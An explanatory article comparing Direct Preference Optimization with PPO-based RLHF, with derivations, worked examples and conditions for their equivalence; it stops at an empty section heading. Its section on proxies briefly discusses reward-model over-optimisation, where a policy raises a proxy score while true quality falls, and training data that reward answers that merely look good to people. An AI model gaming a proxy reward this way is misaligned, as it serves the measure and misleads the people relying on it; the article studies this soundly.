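# Does DPO optimise human preferences or a proxy? Its margin loss compared with PPO-based RLHF

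## What DPO and PPO-based RLHF do, and what the question asks

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Six researchers at Stanford University released it in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped make ChatGPT usable as an assistant. RLHF trains a second network to score answers, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO uses neither the second network nor reinforcement learning. Both methods can start from the same comparisons, but there is dispute over whether they then optimise the same thing, and whether either optimises what people want.

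### Learning from comparisons

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means this probability distribution. Before training it on comparisons, developers fine-tune the model on good example answers, which makes similar answers more probable. They then freeze a copy, called the reference model, and both methods penalise the policy for departing from it.

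The next step is to collect preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe: the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. People often find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. Some of the paper's own experiments depart from this recipe. One uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which holds 170,000 dialogues that each end in two answers from an unidentified language model. In another, a sentiment classifier, not a person, decided which of two film-review continuations was more positive.

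To turn choices into numbers, both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A reward difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as rewards of 3 and 2.

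In this model, the level of disagreement among judges indicates how far apart the rewards of two answers are. If 73 of 100 judges pick answer A, the rewards differ by about 1. If 95 pick it, they differ by about 3. A dataset in which one person labels each pair once doesn't show how judges would split on any single pair.

### The RLHF route

RLHF first fits a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Lambert reports that developers commonly pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting.

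The policy comes second. Its training aims to maximise the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average score of the answers the policy writes. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty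 the policy may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot maximise this objective by ordinary differentiation and use PPO instead. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, PPO makes answers that score better than expected more probable, and the cycle repeats. This training is on-policy because the answers come from the current policy. It also takes a lot of memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four models held in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a component that predicts scores.

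### The DPO route

DPO needs the policy, the reference model and the stored pairs. It has no separate reward model, and the policy writes nothing during training, which makes the method offline. Everything happens through one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

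where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The shape is that of the reward model's loss. In the place of each score stands β times the log of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's, an expression that comes out of the algebra of the KL-regularised objective. This expression is the implicit reward. It is positive for an answer that the policy has made more probable than the reference model does, and negative for one it has made less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, and the DPO loss on a pair depends on nothing else.

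A made-up example with β = 0.1 shows what the margin measures. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values around −50 are ordinary for a short paragraph.

| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (policy = reference model) | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −49 | −52 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
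| Policy B | −52 | −55 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

At the start of training, the margin is zero for every pair, even in this example, where the reference model makes the rejected answer more probable than the preferred one. Policies A and B have the same loss. Policy A has made the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, as one would hope. Policy B has made both less probable, the rejected answer by more, and the preferred answer is now about a seventh as probable as it was at the start.

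On a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the pressure to widen the margin weakens without ever stopping. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), which is one half at the start and under 1% once the margin reaches 5.

The meaning of "margin" varies between papers. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses "preference margin" for the difference before multiplication by β, and "scaled preference margin" for the margin as defined here. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) distinguishes an implicit reward margin, which comes from the policy, from an explicit one, the gap between two scores from a separate reward model. For the same pair of answers, either of these can be large while the other is small.

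DPO took some months to catch on, while practitioners worked out which data suited it and found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert dates its wider adoption to Zephyr-β in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models among the later models that used DPO or a variant of it.

### Four gaps behind the word "proxy"

Figure 1 of Rafailov et al. (2023) is captioned "DPO optimizes for human preferences while avoiding reinforcement learning." Read literally, that is a claim about people. The loss is computed from a dataset of labelled pairs and two language models, so people influence it only through the labels. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. Critics who apply the word to DPO or RLHF may mean any of four such substitutions.

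Preference labels are a proxy for what people want, because a labeller may choose the answer that reads better and miss an error in it. A commenter on a forum post by the researcher Leo Gao (leogao) calls this the "intent-data gap" and describes the risk that the data capture "things that just look good to the human". Many current datasets are a further step removed from what people want because a strong language model does the labelling. Lambert notes that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen model. Those labels in effect record which answer came from the larger model. The gap affects DPO and RLHF equally when they train on the same labels.

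A reward fitted to labels is a proxy for them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call the reward model "an imperfect proxy" and warn that optimising its score too far can make true performance worse. Over-optimisation means that the score keeps rising while quality falls. To study it without paying for human judgements, they used one fixed reward model in place of human labellers and trained another on its labels. This design assumes away any gap between labels and intent. leogao acknowledges this and adds that the omitted mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying the right goal for an AI system. DPO still has the proxy problem without a separate reward model, because its implicit reward is also fitted to the labels.

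Even the fitting step uses a substitute for the real goal, which is to minimise the number of pairs a model puts in the wrong order. That count changes in jumps, which makes it too hard to optimise, so both methods use the smooth logistic loss instead. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss its class of models allows and still order a pair wrongly. Their proof relies on two answers so alike that no model in the class can score them far apart. That case seems to me too narrow to condemn either method in practice, though it does rule out a general guarantee.

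DPO minimises a loss that substitutes for the RLHF objective, KL-regularised reward. The substitution loses nothing if the policy that minimises the loss also maximises the objective. PPO optimises the objective directly, although it may not reach the maximum.

Finally, the margin on stored pairs is a proxy for the quality of generated answers, which are the only answers users see. In the made-up case above, Policy B has lowered the probability of both stored answers. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which may be good or bad. Lambert considers it unclear how this generalises and cites work suggesting that it favours behaviour absent from the training data. RLHF faces a related difficulty because its reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, but it does at least score the answers the policy is writing.

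### Two meanings of "stable"

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" and DPO "stable", and the contrast has become standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls PPO "notoriously unstable". Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, credit DPO with better training stability, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes DPO as a "stable, offline (supervised) optimization procedure". These descriptions all concern whether training proceeds smoothly, without sudden collapses or much tuning of settings.

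One can also ask whether the data and the loss reliably single out one policy, so that a second run, or new labels from the same people, would produce a model that answers in much the same way. Policies A and B have the same loss on their pair but opposite effects on the preferred answer. Other pairs in a real dataset would narrow the choice between them, but how much has to be measured, and a smooth training curve does not show it.

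### The three positions

Rafailov and colleagues hold that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms" and is simply an easier way to do so. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this is true only under a condition on the reference model. Where the condition fails, they argue, DPO maximises improvement over the reference model, which can leave the rejected answer more probable than the preferred one. A third view is that both methods optimise a proxy for what people want, however their formulas are related. Much of the evidence for this on the RLHF side comes from Gao and colleagues. The first two views contradict each other about DPO's loss, but the third is compatible with either, since two methods can share exactly the same objective and both miss what people want.

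## The case that both methods optimise the same objective

Rafailov and colleagues base their claim of a shared objective on a few lines of algebra, not on experiments. They start from the KL-regularised objective, solve for the policy that maximises it, and derive a loss that anyone with preference pairs can compute.

### From the objective to the loss

Suppose we already have a reward function r and want the policy that maximises this objective. Both of its terms are averages over the answers the policy writes, so they merge into one average:

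$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into a minimisation. Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), everything fits inside a single logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

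This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality), so the minimum ought to lie where the policy equals the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all answers don't add up to one. Dividing each value by their sum fixes that. The sum has a name, the partition function:

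$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on the policy in training, so bringing it in only shifts the quantity to minimise by a constant. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

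Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. The formula has little practical use on its own because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens.

Their own step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

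The second term is the implicit reward. The first is as hard to compute as before, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when we substitute this expression for each of them, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

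The right-hand side needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to two stored answers, which are cheap to compute.

DPO replaces π* with a trainable policy and chooses its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. RLHF fits its reward model by the same principle, maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of each preference's probability, averaged over the pairs. The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two answers, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for them, but Lambert notes in his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that practitioners use it far less.

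Yang and colleagues dispute the equivalence, but they grant in an appendix that the substitution is valid whichever answer the best policy favours. They object to how the loss changes the policy during training.

### Three answers worked through

The table applies the formula for the best policy to a prompt with only three possible answers. The rewards are made up, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy | Implicit reward |
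|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.471 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| C | 0.3 | −1 | 0.110 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1.154 (= Z) | 1 | |

Each implicit reward is lower than the original reward by 0.143, which is log Z. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so the margin of A over B is 0.857 + 0.143 = 1, the same as under the original rewards.

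Under the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, B's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.433, even though B has a higher reward than C and is the preferred answer when the two are compared. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, here 0.143, and B's doesn't. A drop in the preferred answer's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that DPO training has departed from the RLHF objective, though critics often hold such drops against DPO.

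To see whether DPO would find this policy, suppose a large number of judges compare A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model a reward difference of 1 means that about 731 in every 1,000 pick A, and the other 269 pick B. DPO trains on both kinds of label, so its average loss on the pair is

$$-0.731 \log \sigma(m) - 0.269 \log \sigma(-m)$$

where m is the margin of A over B. This comes to 0.693 at m = 0, 0.582 at m = 1, 0.665 at m = 2 and 0.855 at m = 3. The minimum lies at exactly 1, because the minority labels penalise any margin larger than the judges' disagreement supports. The loss is also strictly convex in the margin, a fact that Yang and colleagues use in their own proof, so no other margin does equally well.

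The same judges would prefer B to C by 73 to 27 and A to C by 88 to 12, which gives margins of 1 and 2. Given the reference probabilities, only one set of policy probabilities has those margins and sums to one: 0.471, 0.433 and 0.096. DPO finds the best policy without computing Z or using an explicit reward.

### Why a policy can stand in for any reward

A reward model can give answers any scores, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have to come from probabilities that sum to one. If that constraint rules out some rewards, DPO is fitting a narrower family of rewards than RLHF does, and the two methods could learn different policies. Rafailov and colleagues address this problem with two lemmas and a theorem.

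*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt and subtracting 2 from every answer to another gives an equivalent reward function. Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the extra amount cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same best policy. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the table multiplies Z and every entry in the fourth column by about 148, so the probabilities don't change. Comparisons therefore can't reveal the extra amount, but finding the best policy doesn't require it.

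By Theorem 1, every family of equivalent rewards includes one that is the implicit reward of some policy. The proof derives it by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function in the family. In the example, this turns 1, 0 and −1 into 0.857, −0.143 and −1.143. Each family has only one such member, according to a proof in an appendix. If there were two, their policies' probabilities would differ by a constant factor on each prompt. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be 1 and the two members must be the same.

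The requirement that probabilities sum to one therefore doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent, because it only fixes one number per prompt that the preferences don't determine. Teams that train separate reward models often fix that number differently, by shifting the scores so that they average zero. The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. An ordinary language model meets the second requirement because its output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

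This is the basis for Lambert's reading of DPO. He says DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", and he thinks people often miss this and take it to be training a policy directly. In *Lecture 6*, from a course based on the book, he describes the best policy and the reward model as "two views of the same object", so either can be worked out from the other. DPO only goes from a policy to its implicit reward, which takes one division and a logarithm. Going from a reward to its best policy is much harder because it requires Z, which is infeasible to compute for real language.

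On this reading, DPO still fits a reward model, as RLHF does, but writes it as a policy. That policy is already the best one for the fitted reward, so DPO drops only the reinforcement learning stage that follows in RLHF.

### Same objective, different optimiser

RLHF implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from each answer's score, so PPO makes answers with above-average penalised scores more probable. In the three-answer example, there is no penalty at the start of training. The scores are 1, 0 and −1 and their average under the reference model is −0.1, so PPO makes A and B more probable and C less probable. As A becomes more probable, its penalty grows. At the best policy, every answer has a penalised score of 0.143, so none is above average and PPO stops changing the probabilities. That shared score is β log Z, so PPO stops at the policy that the rearranged formula describes.

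DPO never calculates an expected reward or a KL divergence. Both matter only through the form of the implicit reward. By the argument behind Theorem 1, every policy that DPO reaches during training is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. Training searches for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons.

Unfinished runs of the two methods therefore go wrong in different ways. If DPO has reached only half the right margins, its policy is exactly the best one for rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are the wrong rewards. A PPO run stopped halfway has been optimising the right rewards, to the extent that the reward model is accurate, but its policy isn't yet the best one for them.

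The two methods therefore have the "same objective" only in the sense that they finish at the same policy. They optimise different quantities, which can rank other policies in opposite orders. The table compares four policies for the three-answer prompt, with the DPO loss averaged over the three possible pairs at the judges' true preference rates.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL-regularised objective (higher is better) | DPO loss (lower is better) |
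|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | −0.100 | 0.693 |
| Policy X | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.014 | 0.085 | 0.644 |
| Policy Y | 0.247 | 0.617 | 0.136 | 0.037 | 0.569 |
| Best policy | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.143 | 0.510 |

Policy X gives C an implied reward of −3, far below its true reward. Policy Y gives A an implied reward no higher than B's. X scores better on the RLHF objective, but Y has the lower DPO loss. The RLHF objective averages over the answers the policy generates, and X almost never generates C, so its error on C barely lowers its score. The DPO loss averages over the comparisons, and C appears in two of the three pairs, so the same error matters more.

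*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the difference between the two methods in terms of KL divergence. The KL-regularised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the best policy, averaged over the policy's own answers. The paper shows that, in a simplified setting, DPO minimises the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, so the average is over the best policy's answers. Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the best policy. The paper also warns that they need not share a minimum when the possible policies are constrained.

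Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, likewise conclude that under ideal conditions the methods share a solution but differ in their paths and in how fast they converge. They also show that a particular sampling scheme can bring the paths close together in online DPO, which collects new preference labels during training. Some pairs consist of two answers from the current policy. In the others, one answer comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. The gradient of the DPO loss on each prompt then approximates that of the KL-regularised objective, up to a scaling factor. The approximation is good when the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones, but it can break down when rewards are large or the fit is poor. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of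 pairs has no such guarantee about its path.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the best argument that using a separate reward model shouldn't matter. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons. Sampling more answers from the policy produces more scores from the same reward model but no new human judgements, so training a reward model first can lose information about preferences but cannot add any. The paper proves that no information is lost if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards, the language model can represent the best policy, and both optimisations are exact. Under those conditions, RLHF is a longer way of doing maximum likelihood on the same data.

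The two methods still differ in practice in how β works. Lambert calls the KL distance in DPO "static", because the data and β together determine the solution that training moves towards. RL methods take each step on freshly sampled answers, and some runs adjust the strength of the penalty during training. If β is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the best policy for the three answers becomes 0.732, 0.248 and 0.020, and its KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.23 to 0.72. The margin of A over B is still 1, because the judges' preferences are the same. At the solution, β therefore affects how far the policy has to move but not the size of the margins. Lambert's statement that DPO "steps exactly to the solution" is slightly too strong, because a real run may stop short of it, but he describes the target correctly.

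### What the equivalence requires

People who cite the equivalence may mean either of two things. The modest claim is that DPO and RLHF, given the same data, the same reference model and the same β, end at the same policy. The ambitious one is that this policy is also the best possible for the rewards people really have. Shi and colleagues prove the ambitious version for infinite data and exact optimisation, provided that the true reward is one the reward model can express and the best policy is one the language model can express. Spelled out, that takes five conditions:

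- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The labels reflect the true preference rates.
- The data compare every relevant answer.
- The policy can represent any distribution over answers.
- Both optimisations run to completion.

The modest claim does not require the Bradley-Terry condition. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers people who disagree about what they value, so that no single reward explains their choices. The paper shows that DPO and RLHF still arrive at the same policy, because both fit the same maximum-likelihood reward to the pooled data. However, that policy does not maximise people's average utility. Suppose half the judges rate A above B by 3 and the other half rate B above A by 1. On average A is ahead by 1, but only about 61% of choices in the pooled data go to A. Both methods therefore fit a reward difference of only 0.45.

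Labels have to reflect true preference rates because, as the worked example showed, minority votes keep a margin at its proper size. If every label on a pair favours A, no finite margin minimises the loss, and Yang and colleagues base their argument on this case. One label per pair can be enough in principle, since labels on many similar pairs average out, but only if the model treats those pairs alike.

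An example with three answers illustrates the coverage condition. If judges compare only A and B, the data determine the ratio of A's probability to B's, but not the probability of C. A policy that writes C 90% of the time, A 5.2% and B 4.8% still has the correct margin of 1. Comparing A with B and B with C would be enough, without comparing A with C. A related difficulty is that the answers in real datasets often come from some other model. When that model wasn't available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, to bring it closer to the source of the data.

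In theory, poor coverage hurts RLHF just as much, because the comparisons leave the reward for C undetermined too. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the two methods have the same set of optima no matter how few pairs there are or which answers they include. But when there are many optima, the theorem doesn't guarantee that two real training runs will reach the same one.

The condition on the policy is the hardest for a real network to meet. Shi and colleagues point out that the original analysis treats rewards and policies as tables with a separate adjustable entry for every prompt and answer. A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts, so changing one answer's probability changes others. A more flexible network can come closer to meeting the condition, but with finite data it can also fit individual noisy labels more easily, which makes the true preference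 rates harder to recover.

Running both optimisations to completion matters because, as Policies X and Y show, progress by one measure may not be progress by the other before the optimum is reached. Swamy and colleagues tried to match their theory's conditions in summarisation experiments, using the same starting model, the same data and the DPO loss throughout. They still got better results when a reward model labelled fresh answers from the policy. If their proof is right, at least one of its assumptions fails in ordinary training.

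## The case that DPO maximises a margin instead

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the labels reflect true preference rates, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. If every label for a pair favours the same answer, no finite margin minimises DPO's loss. Critics conclude that DPO on such data keeps widening margins past the point that maximises the RLHF objective.

### What one training step changes

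Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss. Written in terms of the margin m, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with both pushes scaled by the weight σ(−m). The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2 but only 0.12 at 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

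The effect is easiest to see in a policy that is a table with one adjustable score per answer and a softmax that converts the scores to probabilities. A training step on one pair raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. The preferred answer always becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. Answers outside the pair lose probability if the preferred answer was already more probable than the rejected one, and gain it otherwise. These results may not hold for a neural network, because its answers share parameters.

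DPO's gradient has no equivalent of the growing penalty that eventually stops PPO. The reference model affects each step only through the gradient's weight, which shrinks as the margin grows but never turns negative. On a single pair, therefore, only the minority of labels that prefer the other response reduce the margin.

### How disagreement sets the best margin

Let p be the share of labels on a pair that prefer answer A to answer B, and let m be A's margin over B. The slope of the average loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p, where σ(m) is the preference rate the margin implies. As m increases, the loss falls until σ(m) reaches p and then rises, so it is lowest at m = log(p/(1 − p)).

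| Share of labels preferring A | Best margin | Change in the odds of A over B, β = 1 | Change in the odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.0 | × 2.7 | × 22,000 |
| 90% | 2.2 | × 9 | × 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 4.6 | × 99 | × 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | × 999 | × 10³⁰ |
| 100% | none | no limit | no limit |

The first row matches the comparison of A with B in the three-answer example, where the best margin equalled the reward difference.

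Small samples can hide disagreement. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pair on which 80% of people prefer one answer. The right margin is 1.39, but a single label is always unanimous, three labels are unanimous 52% of the time, and five are unanimous 33% of the time.

Even with one label per pair, margins can stay finite if the model treats similar pairs alike, but this limit disappears if the model is flexible enough to fit every label separately.

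### Growth without a limit

Statisticians call data separable when some setting of a model's parameters classifies every example correctly. For DPO, this means some policy gives every labelled pair a positive margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that when gradient descent minimises the logistic loss of a linear classifier on separable data, the weights grow for ever, because the loss approaches zero but no finite weights bring it to zero.

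Their result covers DPO exactly when the policy is a table of scores. The margin on a pair is then β times the amount by which the preferred answer's score has risen relative to the rejected one's. This margin is linear in the scores, so DPO on a table is logistic regression.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number. When a tabular policy is trained on a single pair with small steps, reaching a margin of 5 takes about 56 times as long as reaching a margin of 1, and reaching 10 takes about 8,100 times as long as reaching 1. A practical run therefore ends at a finite margin, which depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

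The relative sizes of the weights do converge. Soudry and colleagues show that they approach those of the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. In that sense, DPO on separable data does maximise a margin, although their margin is divided by the size of the weights and DPO's isn't. They also note that training with Adam, an adaptive optimiser common in deep learning, leads towards a different classifier.

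Large weights needn't be a problem for an ordinary classifier. Doubling them all leaves every example in the same class, and Soudry and colleagues argue that continuing to train after the classifier stops making errors on the training data can still improve accuracy on new data. Scale does matter for a policy, because the size of a margin determines how often the model writes an answer. If every implicit reward doubles, a pair whose odds were three times those of the reference model now has odds nine times those of the reference model. Doubling all the scores of an RLHF reward model has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

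### Why the KL penalty loses its force

Azar and colleagues put RLHF and DPO into a more general family of objectives, which they call ΨPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

μ is the policy that generated the comparison answers, P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. β appears as τ in the paper. If Ψ converts a preference rate q into its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

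Log-odds have no upper limit. An increase from 50% to 73% adds one unit, but so does an increase from 99% to 99.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and outweigh any finite KL penalty, so if everyone prefers A to B, the best policy gives B zero probability at every value of β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more one-sided, and that small samples worsen the problem by making preferences look more one-sided than they are.

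Their remedy is to set Ψ(q) = q, so that the policy maximises its average preference rate against μ. That rate can't exceed 1, and the penalty keeps its force. They call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and derive a loss for stored pairs, which up to a constant factor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

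The difference between the two logarithms is the margin divided by β. Its target is 1/(2β), which corresponds to a margin of one half for any β. The loss is the same for an overshoot as for a shortfall of the same size.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and everyone prefers A. IPO's optimal policy produces A 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy produces A 100% of the time at all three values of β.

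IPO avoids infinite margins by changing the objective, so it isn't a more faithful version of RLHF. If 73% of people prefer A in the same two-answer case, the Bradley-Terry reward difference is about 1. DPO recovers that difference given the true preference rate, whereas IPO's best margin is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23.

Azar and colleagues also trained policies over three answers with Adam for 18,000 steps, repeating each setting with ten random seeds. The data contained one label for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO moved nearly all probability to A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. Soudry and colleagues' result implies the same outcome for DPO under plain gradient descent. The scores of A, B and C change in the proportions 1, 0 and −1, and the gaps between them keep growing until they outweigh any starting probabilities.

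Another experiment in the paper, with four possible answers, is harder to interpret. The paper reports that at β = 0.1, DPO favoured an answer that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO favoured an answer that beats every rival 75% of the time. But if all pairs come up equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by the sum of their win rates against each rival, which is 2.25 for IPO's choice and 1.49 for DPO's. DPO's loss should then favour IPO's choice too, so the reported failure may come from the sampled data or the training run. All these experiments use a handful of abstract answers, and the paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

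### Reward models use the same loss

A defender of DPO can reply that RLHF has the same weakness. RLHF's reward model minimises the same logistic loss on the same labels, so if annotators always prefer the same answer in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows towards infinity. The best policy for an infinite difference never writes the rejected answer. The objection then applies to the data and the logistic loss, whichever method uses them.

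The mathematics supports this reply. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues extend the equivalence of DPO and RLHF to preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser. They add this condition to exclude rewards that diverge to infinity, and one-sided labels violate it for both methods.

They answer that, in practice, developers regularise reward models, which end up underfitted and give finite scores even where an exact fit to the labels would require infinite ones. Because the scores are finite, the KL penalty still constrains the policy. They argue that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

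Stopping DPO early gives similar protection, because the margins are then finite. RLHF's practical advantage is that developers can choose how closely to fit the labels separately from how far the policy may then move, whereas in DPO the length of training affects both. They can check a reward model on held-out comparisons before training a policy against it. This separation seems a good reason to expect RLHF to be less affected, but Azar and colleagues don't test it, since their experiments compare only DPO and IPO.

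### A perfect loss without good answers

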